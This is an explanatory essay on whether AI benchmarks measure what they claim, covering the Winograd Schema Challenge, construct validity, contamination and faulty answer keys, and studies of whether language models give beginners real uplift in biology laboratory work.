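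Levesque set conditions to rule out easier methods. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give examples of pairs that break them. One is about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". To solve it, a program only needs to know that pills don't get pregnant. In another, a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A program could solve this one by counting how often words appear together in text, since "racecar" and "fast" often do.

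The pairs were the main protection against shortcuts. The two sentences in each pair differ by one word, which changes the correct answer, so any method that ignores that word gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun, for example, will score 50% on average, no better than guessing.

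In 2012, Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern called the Winograd Schema Challenge "Google-proof". They wrote that "having access to a large corpus of English text would likely not help much" (quoted in Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, *Back to Square One*, 2021), unless someone had posted the answers online.

The scores stayed near chance for several years and then rose quickly. The 2018 figure below comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), and the others come from Kocijan and colleagues.

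| Date | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronoun problems from published writing, used in the only official competition | 58% |
| 2018 | 285 Winograd sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 Winograd sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | 273 Winograd sentences | 90.1% |

People score about 95% on the benchmark. The system that reached 90.1% was RoBERTa, a transformer that had learned from a large corpus of English, which turned out to help a great deal. Researchers then trained it further on WinoGrande, about 44,000 similar sentences that they had paid members of the public to write.

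### Shortcuts and stricter scoring

A shortcut is a way of scoring well on a test without the ability the test was meant to detect. In 2018, before the big rise in scores, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues asked in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* whether better results on the challenge were real progress. According to Kocijan and colleagues, they found that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can pick the roof simply because people talk about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees.

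These sentences account for very little of the 90%. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. Elazar and colleagues retrained the RoBERTa system, and it scored 89.7% on the full set and 89.5% without the sentences Trichelair's group had identified.

They then scored the model more strictly, giving a point only if it got both sentences of a pair right. They also removed parts of the sentences to see whether the model could still answer.

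| What the model saw | Single sentences correct | Both sentences of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Whole sentences | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Sentences without the two nouns | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |

The scores for whole sentences mean that the model made 28 mistakes and failed on 28 of the 136 pairs, so each mistake was in a different pair. In each pair it failed, the model chose the same noun both times, despite the altered word. In the other 108 pairs, it changed its answer when the word changed, which it couldn't have done by a habit such as choosing the nearest noun.

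The results with the nouns removed are more worrying for anyone who assumes the test measures common sense. The trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. Elazar and colleagues expected people to be unable to solve such sentences properly, so they took scores above chance as a sign of shortcuts. But a person given this fragment and the two options could probably use common sense to work out that the trophy was supposed to go in the suitcase, so some of the success may be legitimate. The model may also have memorized the original sentence, which appears all over the web.

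Another concern was the extra training on WinoGrande. In one Winograd sentence, a ball crashes through a table because it is made of steel, and a WinoGrande training sentence mentions that steel is harder than wood. A model could learn that fact from the training and still know little about other materials. Elazar and colleagues therefore tested models without this training. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and asked whether "large" or "small" should fill the gap in "the trophy is too ...".

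The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got both sentences right in 58% of the Winograd pairs but only 21% of the WinoGrande pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models "perform randomly". That describes the WinoGrande result but not the 58%, which they discounted because the Winograd set contains shortcuts. WinoGrande has faults too. Kocijan and colleagues say its sentences often break Levesque's rules. The experiment shows that the extra training made a big difference, but not that the models knew nothing useful beforehand.

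Sentences in WinoGrande have a blank instead of a pronoun. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) paraphrased each sentence in one part of the benchmark so that the blank came at the end. A model that understands the original should do about as well on the paraphrase, but all ten models they tested did worse. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, and the largest Gemma 2 model from 66% to 56%.

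The rewording may not account for the whole fall, because the scoring changed as well. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues put each option in the blank and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words that followed. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. Models might score lower this way even when they understand both versions equally well. The scoring method matters, since Google had reported 83.7% for the same Gemma model on WinoGrande, although perhaps on a different part of it.

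### What the designers concluded

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* has an unusual group of authors. Davis and Morgenstern had helped build the test, and Gary Marcus is a well-known critic of language models. As a graduate student, Vid Kocijan had led the work on the system that scored 72.5%.

They concluded that the challenge was natural for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what these pronouns mean, machines would have to use it too. Hofstadter, whose prediction about chess had rested on a similar assumption, warned Davis against this one in an email in February 2011. He expected the challenge to produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would do nothing to solve the problem of understanding. Two months later the computer scientist Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that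 a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge.

Kocijan and colleagues had two kinds of evidence that the systems still lacked common sense: the experiments by Elazar's group, and the nonsense that language models of the time often produced outside the test. They admitted that the experiments mainly concerned models specially trained on sentences like those in the test, and did not cover newer models that did well without such training. So they had good reason to say that passing the test did not prove common sense, but the test could not show whether the newer models had acquired any.

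They doubted that any test of many short examples of one simple task would be adequate, because someone can always train a system on more examples of the same kind. They suggested asking a system to read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or to carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. People would have to judge the results, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

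Later systems scored above 90%. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed five badly written questions from a sample of 200 and gave the other 195 to the leading models of January 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made three mistakes and OpenAI's o1 made five. The weakest of the 24 systems, Mistral Small, made 39. Most of the systems failed a question in which stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". They answered that "it" was the pen instead of the coffee.

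All those models are now old. Developers rarely run a benchmark once it is saturated, so people have shown little interest in how often the best systems of 2026 still confuse a pen with a cup of coffee. Many other benchmarks are also saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 were highly saturated.

### Construct validity and its parts

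Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before computer scientists did. Nobody can check a personality questionnaire against the personality itself, so in 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to use indirect evidence to judge whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They called this property construct validity. It has several parts, and a test can do well on one and badly on another.

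A test has content validity if its questions represent all the important aspects of the ability. Kocijan and colleagues note that the Winograd sentences deal with physical objects, space and social life, but almost never with what one person believes about another's beliefs. The sentences also rarely involve farming or crafts such as knitting. Psychologists call such gaps construct underrepresentation.

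A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability. If two tests of common sense rank ten models in nearly opposite orders, at least one of them is measuring something else.

Discriminant validity requires a test's scores to agree less closely with tests of different abilities than with tests of the same ability. If the models that do best on Winograd sentences are always the ones that do best at spelling, history and algebra, the Winograd score may reflect some general quality, such as model size, and be weak evidence of common sense in particular.

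A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast performance later or in other settings. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the facts about fitting a trophy into a suitcase are also needed to plan how to load a container. If Winograd scores had predictive validity for this kind of knowledge, models with higher scores would make better loading plans.

Bean and colleagues looked for this sort of evidence in their November 2025 review. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language model benchmarks and found 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read them and kept 445. The experts then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what it claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its conclusions.

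Almost every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Around 12% took all their questions from readily available material, and another 27% took some of them from it. Relying on such material can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on one won't predict how well the model handles less convenient numbers.

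Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. About 35% compared the results with another benchmark of a similar ability, and 31% compared them with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so many of the small differences reported between systems may have been due to chance.

Two experts independently coded 46 of the review's papers, and their agreement was only moderate. The experts also judged what the papers reported, and a benchmark can measure an ability well even if its designers didn't show that it does. But until someone provides that evidence, users have to trust that the benchmark measures the ability it is named after.

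### When two tests of validity disagree

Researchers can look for discriminant validity with factor analysis, a statistical method also used to study intelligence tests. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, researchers use the method to look for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would explain the pattern.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied this method to a public leaderboard of language models and found a dominant factor that seemed to reflect mostly model size. Larger models tend to be more capable, so this factor isn't meaningless, but it means that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark might reflect a special talent for reasoning or just the model's size. Kearns proposed a statistical model that separates size from more specific capabilities. It predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than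 an existing method that forecasts from a summary of a language model's other benchmark scores.

In *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026), Zhu asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything that academic benchmarks don't. Zhu used scores from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. It listed 548 model configurations, and one model could appear several times with different settings. Of these configurations, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, four of which were economic.

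Zhu tested this in two ways. In the structural test, he checked whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own after controlling for the tendency of newer models to be better at everything. They did not. Scores on all twelve benchmarks rose and fell together so closely that he found only one factor using the rule he had set in advance.

Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and tried to predict them from the other eleven, using either a single overall score or three factors. If the benchmarks measured only one thing, the extra factors should not have improved the predictions, but they did.

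Both results can be correct, because the tests have different thresholds. The economic benchmarks count as a separate factor only if they share a pattern strong enough to stand out from the noise, but even a faint pattern can improve a prediction. The extra factors improved predictions only slightly, reducing the error by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average score gives an error of about 1. They also helped predict the eight other benchmarks, so whatever they captured was not specific to paid work. With prediction methods based on decision trees instead, the single score did better.

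A buyer who wants to know whether a system will be useful in an office should be cautious about both results. Zhu's predictive test uses scores on some benchmarks to predict scores on another, and doesn't measure how systems perform in jobs. The four economic benchmarks could pass every test of this kind and still predict performance poorly in the work they imitate.

### Severe tests

Validity studies compare many systems. When judging one system's pass, it can help to ask whether the system would probably have failed without the ability. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, developing an idea of Popper's, calls a test of a claim severe if the claim would probably fail it if false. She argues that passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the test is severe.

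A high score can be strong evidence against one explanation of how a system got it and weak evidence against another. A system that was guessing would have practically no chance of scoring 90% on 273 Winograd sentences, so the result rules out guessing. It is much weaker evidence against the system having used word associations, because we don't know how high a system could score that way.

Bayes' theorem can put numbers on this. The calculation is not Mayo's, since she rates tests by how well they would expose an error and does not assign probabilities to claims. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that you think there is a 20% chance that a system has common sense. If it does have common sense, it will pass a certain test with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, it will pass with probability 0.60 by using shortcuts.

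Out of 1,000 such systems, 190 of the 200 with common sense would pass, and so would 480 of the 800 without it. Only 190 of those 670 passes, or about 28%, would come from systems with common sense. So a pass should raise your credence, or degree of belief, that a system has common sense from 20% to about 28%.

Now suppose someone alters the test so that the shortcuts stop working, and the chance of passing without common sense falls from 0.60 to 0.05. Only 40 of the 800 systems without common sense now pass. Of the 230 passes, 190 come from systems with common sense, so a pass raises your credence that a system has common sense from 20% to about 83%.

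The likelihood ratio summarises the difference. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

| | Original test | Altered test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with the ability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of passing without it | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.6 | 19 |
| Credence after a pass | 28% | 83% |
| Credence after a failure | 3% | 1% |

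The bottom row shows that failing a test, even the original one, is strong evidence that a system lacks common sense, because a system with common sense would fail only one time in 20. The early failures on the Winograd sentences were therefore more informative than the later successes.

The chance of passing without the ability is the hardest number to estimate in practice. Researchers would need systems that they knew lacked common sense, but whether a system lacks it is usually the point in dispute. They can estimate the chance roughly with controls, such as removing the nouns from the sentences, or with questions where the obvious word association points to the wrong answer. Altering a test can also make a system that has the ability less likely to pass. Three people checked 100 of the *WinoWhat* paraphrases, and all three found 85 acceptable. The other 15 might cause a model to fail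 even if it has common sense.

Running many tests adds little evidence if the same shortcut works on all of them. A pass on the original test multiplies the odds that a system has common sense by about 1.6, which raises a credence of 20% to about 28%. Ten passes would raise it to 96% if they were independent, meaning that a system without common sense had a fresh 60% chance each time. But if such a system passed the first test with a shortcut that also works on the second, it will almost certainly pass again, as will a system with common sense. The second pass is then about equally likely either way, so your credence should stay near 28%.

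Kearns suggests that although individual mathematics benchmarks have problems, combining many of them should improve our estimate of mathematical ability "simply by the law of large numbers". Combining them helps with errors that vary between benchmarks, such as occasional wrong answers in the marking scheme, but doesn't remove a flaw they all share. If ten sets of word problems allow the same easy shortcut, using all ten is little better than using one, and a single test that blocks the shortcut can be more informative than all ten.

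### Contamination and flawed answer keys

A severe test can lose its severity after publication if its questions, or close copies of them, end up in a system's training data. This is called contamination. It raises the chance that the system will pass without having the ability, because the system may have memorized the answers.

The Winograd sentences have been on the web for more than a decade. Gevers and colleagues report that RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, contains 58% of them, and that another collection, the Pile, contains about 30%. When the test's designers called it Google-proof, they made an exception for this situation. WinoGrande's creators kept the answers to their final test set private, and only about 1% of the sentences in the part that Gevers and colleagues used appear to be online. The comparison by Gevers and colleagues suggested that memorisation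 had little effect on WinoGrande scores.

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. This method misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't use it if the developer keeps the training data secret. A match also doesn't prove that the model remembered the sentence. The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls.

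Errors in the answer key cause the opposite problem, because a system with the ability can lose marks for correct answers. Vendrow and colleagues gave samples from fifteen popular benchmarks to several language models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. One school mathematics problem mentioned 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the official answer was 2. Another began with ten cattle stalls and later referred to "the twenty stalls". The researchers discarded 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K and about a third of the sample from one reading comprehension benchmark.

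On most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent mistakes came from faulty questions or official answers. On the Winograd set, though, only about a tenth of the mistakes disappeared when Vendrow and colleagues cleaned it, so most were real errors about what a pronoun refers to. Their method can't detect a wrong official answer that every model agrees with, so there are probably more faults than they found.

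SWE-bench Verified, for a time the most prominent test of whether AI systems can program, had both problems. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real open-source project. The system receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and has to change the code to fix it. Automatic tests that the system can't see then check whether the repair works. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after paying programmers to remove unsuitable tasks.

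In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported the findings in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Of the 138 often-failed tasks OpenAI examined, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that isn't in the task description. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks, which is hard to prevent because the original repairs are public.

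The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks OpenAI chose because models found them difficult. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A programmer who solved every task correctly, but in their own way, might therefore score only about 84%. Epoch AI, which had no product in the competition, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Flawed tests make good systems look worse than they are, while contamination makes systems look better, but the two faults don't cancel out. Nobody knows how large either effect is, and on some tasks they combine. If a test requires a detail that the task description leaves out, a system is most likely to pass by remembering the original repair, so a model that has memorised it can beat one that is better at programming.

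## What if the test covers only part of the knowledge the task needs?

A test with a correct answer key, no leaked questions and no shortcuts can still be a poor guide to a task if it leaves out something the task requires. This problem is called construct underrepresentation, and the Winograd sentences had it too. In a 1989 chapter on validity, the psychologist Samuel Messick treated it as one of two main reasons tests fail to measure the abilities they are named after. The other is that something irrelevant to the ability raises or lowers scores, as shortcuts and wrong answer keys do.

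Learner drivers in many countries take a written test before a practical one. A learner who knows the rules of the road can get full marks on the written test and still be unable to steer. Adding more questions about road signs wouldn't reveal this, because an examiner can only test steering by watching the learner drive.

The written test is still useful because a bad enough score shows that a learner is unfit to drive. If she doesn't know what a red light means, she is unfit however well she steers. But a good score rules out only one of the possible reasons to fail her.

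AI researchers have met the same difficulty in laboratory biology. They have tested models on written questions about laboratory work and given models of the same generation to beginners as assistants in a real laboratory. The models did far better on the questions than the beginners did in the laboratory.

### Knowledge that people don't put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. Polanyi had earlier worked out how cyclists stay upright. When a cyclist starts to fall to one side, she turns the handlebars towards that side, and for a given tilt the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it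 doesn't help anyone ride.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that people use the word "tacit" for three different things. One, which he called relational, is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, assume everyone already knows it, or haven't noticed that it matters.

Somatic knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. A physicist can write down Polanyi's rule for balancing, and an engineer can build a robot that balances on a bicycle, but a person can't calculate fast enough to use the rule while riding.

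Collective knowledge belongs to a community. For example, cycling through busy traffic takes a sense of when drivers will give way. This differs between cities and changes over the years, and people learn it by taking part in the traffic. Collins thinks machines could in principle have relational and somatic knowledge, but can't have collective knowledge unless they can join in social life as people do.

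Much of this goes back to a study Collins published in 1974. He interviewed physicists at British laboratories who were trying to copy a new gas laser from a Canadian defence laboratory. None of them got one to work from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had built a working laser, and contact with a go-between who hadn't built one didn't help.

One obstacle was that the laser worked only if a certain electrical lead was short. Some physicists with working lasers didn't realise this, so they couldn't mention it. A visitor who copied the layout could get the length right without knowing why it mattered. Once physicists understood the reason, they could pass it on in a sentence. The knowledge had been relational all along, although it must have looked like a knack.

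People who argue that AI faces a barrier in biology usually say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a system that works with text can't supply. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera says that delicate procedures require muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn from a mentor, "not from reading the entire internet". The argument is most plausible for somatic knowledge, such as muscle memory. Relational knowledge may well be written down somewhere, such as in a forum post or the appendix of a thesis, even if no textbook contains it.

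Much of the research is about safety, because the skills used in vaccine research could also help someone produce a dangerous virus. Researchers therefore want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with its help than without it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit, tried to measure some of this knowledge with a written test, the Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

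SecureBio also gave virologists questions that matched their own specialities. They could use the internet but not language models or colleagues, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

The strict marking may make the gap look bigger than it is. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer must pick out all the true ones. If every question had five statements and each judgement were independent, someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get 22% of the questions right, and a model that judged 85% correctly would get 44%.

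The virologists were also at an unusual disadvantage because they had to answer without their colleagues' help. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls that during his PhD he regularly took his problems to several colleagues and showed them pictures of his cells and pages of his notebook. A few virologists agreed on each official answer, and he thinks the models do well because their training text contains what hundreds of specialists have written. On this view, the model is more like a large group of ordinary virologists than a single brilliant one. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that newer models score between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

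SecureBio described the questions as "Google-proof", as the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge had described theirs, but models trained on text did well on both. If the claim was that text contains no laboratory know-how of any kind, these results refute it. Much of what virologists tell each other in meetings turned out to be scattered through written text, and a model trained on enough of it could learn it.

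But the test covers relational knowledge much better than somatic knowledge. Before a question can be written, someone must have noticed the problem and recorded the relevant details, and the question writer must then describe it in words or supply a photograph. A beginner at the bench may not see that anything is wrong. The test also doesn't require anyone to carry out the answer.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had published about testing their models for biological risk, which for four of them was apparently nothing. Ho and Berg considered SecureBio's test the most informative of the common ones, but noted that multiple-choice tests generally don't measure somatic knowledge. They concluded that a low score on such tests is reassuring and a high one "highly ambiguous", just as failing a written driving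 test shows that someone isn't ready to drive but passing it doesn't show that they can. They also suspected that sceptics were exaggerating the importance of somatic knowledge, since expert virologists don't seem to treat it as much more important than other obstacles.

### Beginners at a computer

A model's score doesn't show whether a beginner can get the same answers from it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, including SecureBio's test. Ten of the novices had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and worked on successive problems with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, and typically did one long task either with or without a model. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

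The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This ratio doesn't show how well either group did, since a rise from 5% to 21% and one from 20% to 83% are both about fourfold. But Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts on four of the question sets, and novices with models beat experts without models on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices with models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times.

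The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. On SecureBio's test, a person who copied o3's answers would have scored about 44%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people weren't using the models as effectively as they could have, which is probably true. But the study also has the same gap as the written tests, because a novice could raise her score by passing on what the model told her, without doing anything the model couldn't do alone. The fourfold uplift is good evidence that ordinary people can obtain expert answers, but almost no evidence of what they could do with them.

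### Beginners in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people at most. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zhang's novices used largely the same models, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain a difference between the two studies.

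The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as time allowed. The judges didn't know which group had produced the results. The main measure, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

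Only four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without succeeded at all three. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Most of these forecasters expected more people to succeed.

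| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Rates that the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off. Perhaps people who have had a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference from the other groups could be due to chance.

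The trial had so few successes that it could have detected only a very large effect, so it doesn't show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of finding a significant result. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

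To get a better estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial: the three core tasks, a preparatory exercise and a measurement task. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight. It suggests that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that there is about an 85% probability that models help at all. People with models also got further through the procedures. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

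The results for single tasks don't fit a somatic-knowledge barrier very well. Growing cells depends on clean handling and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which beginners traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard for that reason, but 55% of the people without models managed it. Of the people with models, 69% did, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success was the largest in the trial, although it narrowly missed statistical significance. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, where they had to analyse sequences and often got them wrong. If somatic knowledge had been the main obstacle, we would expect the models to help with sequence analysis and not with growing cells.

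Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This supports the idea that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. But it counts against the claim that beginners need a mentor, because a video can't correct their mistakes.

### Why the models helped so little

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations, and both may be true. The first is that experts write the questions in written tests, using technical language and including the details that matter. An expert can also often recognise a bad answer from a model and ask a better question, while a beginner may do neither. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

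The other explanation is that the participants didn't use the models well, so the trial understated what the models could do. Everyone had a four-hour lesson beforehand, but 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, which is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. A METR post (2026) by a co-author of the trial makes the general point that a trial like this measures the model together with people's skill at using it, and that it may take months for people to learn to use a new model or for other companies to build tools around it.

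The trial offers little support for this second explanation, though. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were those who uploaded more pictures. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Over the same period, the group without them grew more convinced that models would have helped.

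Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague (2026) found better evidence for the first explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Working for SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a step in the DNA task done entirely on a computer, where participants had to choose the right components and a method for joining them.

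The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as getting the components right, but many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used components and a method that could have worked in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so failures in the hands-on work were less common than the original count suggested.

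So at least part of the apparent lack of manual skill came from bad advice, or from people failing to obtain good advice. The 41% may overstate the skill of participants as a whole, because those who chose correctly were probably more careful and might have been better with their hands too. Even so, 17 of the 29 who had a workable plan failed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

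The trial may also have overstated how much models would help outside it. The organisers supplied the laboratory and every material, and Hong and colleagues warn against inferring from the results that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone. A trial, like a written test, is a proxy for the real task, although it leaves out less.

### Can words replace tacit knowledge?

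Two RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey, reject the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier at all. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier create a false sense of security. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that they see tacit knowledge as a set of separate capabilities, rather than a single thing a person has or lacks, and that a model may be able to give guidance in words about each one. The wire in Collins's laser is a good example of such a capability.

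They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily put into words, so anything a model explains stops being tacit. This makes the claim that no text can supply tacit knowledge true by definition, so no result could refute it. The useful question is how much of a particular task depends on knowledge that nobody can put into words.

The first of Brent and McKelvey's two kinds of evidence is the case of a Norwegian terrorist who had no scientific training but taught himself difficult chemistry, largely from the internet. His notes show that he had to choose between methods and solve unexpected problems. His success refutes the claim that nobody can do such work without a mentor, but it doesn't show that he got the skill from reading, since he could have acquired it by practising. It is also a single success, and people who try the same thing and fail seldom leave a record.

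The other evidence is a set of conversations in which three models from 2024 gave guidance for a demanding laboratory task. Brent and McKelvey judged the guidance accurate, but nobody in the study tried to follow it. Like the written tests, the conversations therefore don't show whether such guidance is enough to do the task, and the laboratory trial is better evidence on that question.

A study of mathematics tutors better supports part of their argument. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, started from real conversations in which a child makes a mistake and a tutor replies. They had GPT-4o compare the replies of expert and novice tutors and list the steps the experts seemed to follow. Earlier researchers had obtained a similar list by interviewing expert tutors. Cho and colleagues then had several hundred people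 who had never taught mathematics reply to children's mistakes, using one of the two lists or neither.

People who had the model's list wrote better replies than people who had the experts' own list. The experts evidently knew things they hadn't mentioned when asked, as Polanyi would have expected, but what they did showed traces of that knowledge, and the model could put some of it into words. GPT-4o itself did most of the scoring, which is a weakness, although Cho and colleagues had experienced tutors rate a sample of the replies as a check.

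In written tutoring, the expert's whole performance is text, so a language model can examine all of it. Text records very little of what a biologist does by hand. A model that learned from video of people at work might pick up more, in which case the barrier would apply only to systems that learn from text alone.

### Explanation, skill and judgement

A simple calculation shows how a large improvement on a test can turn into a small one in the laboratory. Suppose that a beginner succeeds only if she has a correct explanation of what to do, carries it out properly with her hands, and makes the right decision when a result is unclear. Suppose also that the chances of these are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and that they are independent. Her chance of success is

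0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03

Now she gets a model that raises her chance of a correct explanation to 0.9 and changes nothing else:

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09

A written test of explanations would show a rise from 30% to 90%, while her chance of doing the task rises from 3% to 9%. Even perfect explanations would raise that chance only to 10%. For someone whose manual skill and judgement were both at 0.9, the same model would raise the chance of success from 24% to 73%. We can't tell from the test score alone which of these people is using the model.

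The calculation assumes that explanations have no effect on manual skill, but people disagree about that. A model might tell the beginner that she is working too fast, or recognise from a photograph what she did wrong. Let *r* be the share of her manual failures that good advice would prevent. Her chance of carrying out the work properly is then 0.2 + 0.8*r*, and her overall chance of success is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*r*) × 0.5.

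| Share of manual failures that advice prevents (*r*) | Chance of doing the manual work properly | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 45% |

Someone who thinks the missing knowledge is in the body expects *r* to be close to 0. Brent and McKelvey's argument implies that it is much higher. If only a quarter of the manual failures are preventable, the model multiplies her original 3% chance by six instead of three. Advice could also improve her judgement. If her judgement rose from 0.5 to 0.8 with *r* at 0.25, her chance would be about 29%.

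Repeated attempts can also raise her chance of success. If she can try ten times and the attempts are independent, a 3% chance becomes 26% and a 9% chance becomes 61%. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Someone who repeats the same mistake every time gains nothing from trying again, while someone who learns from her mistakes gains more than this calculation suggests.

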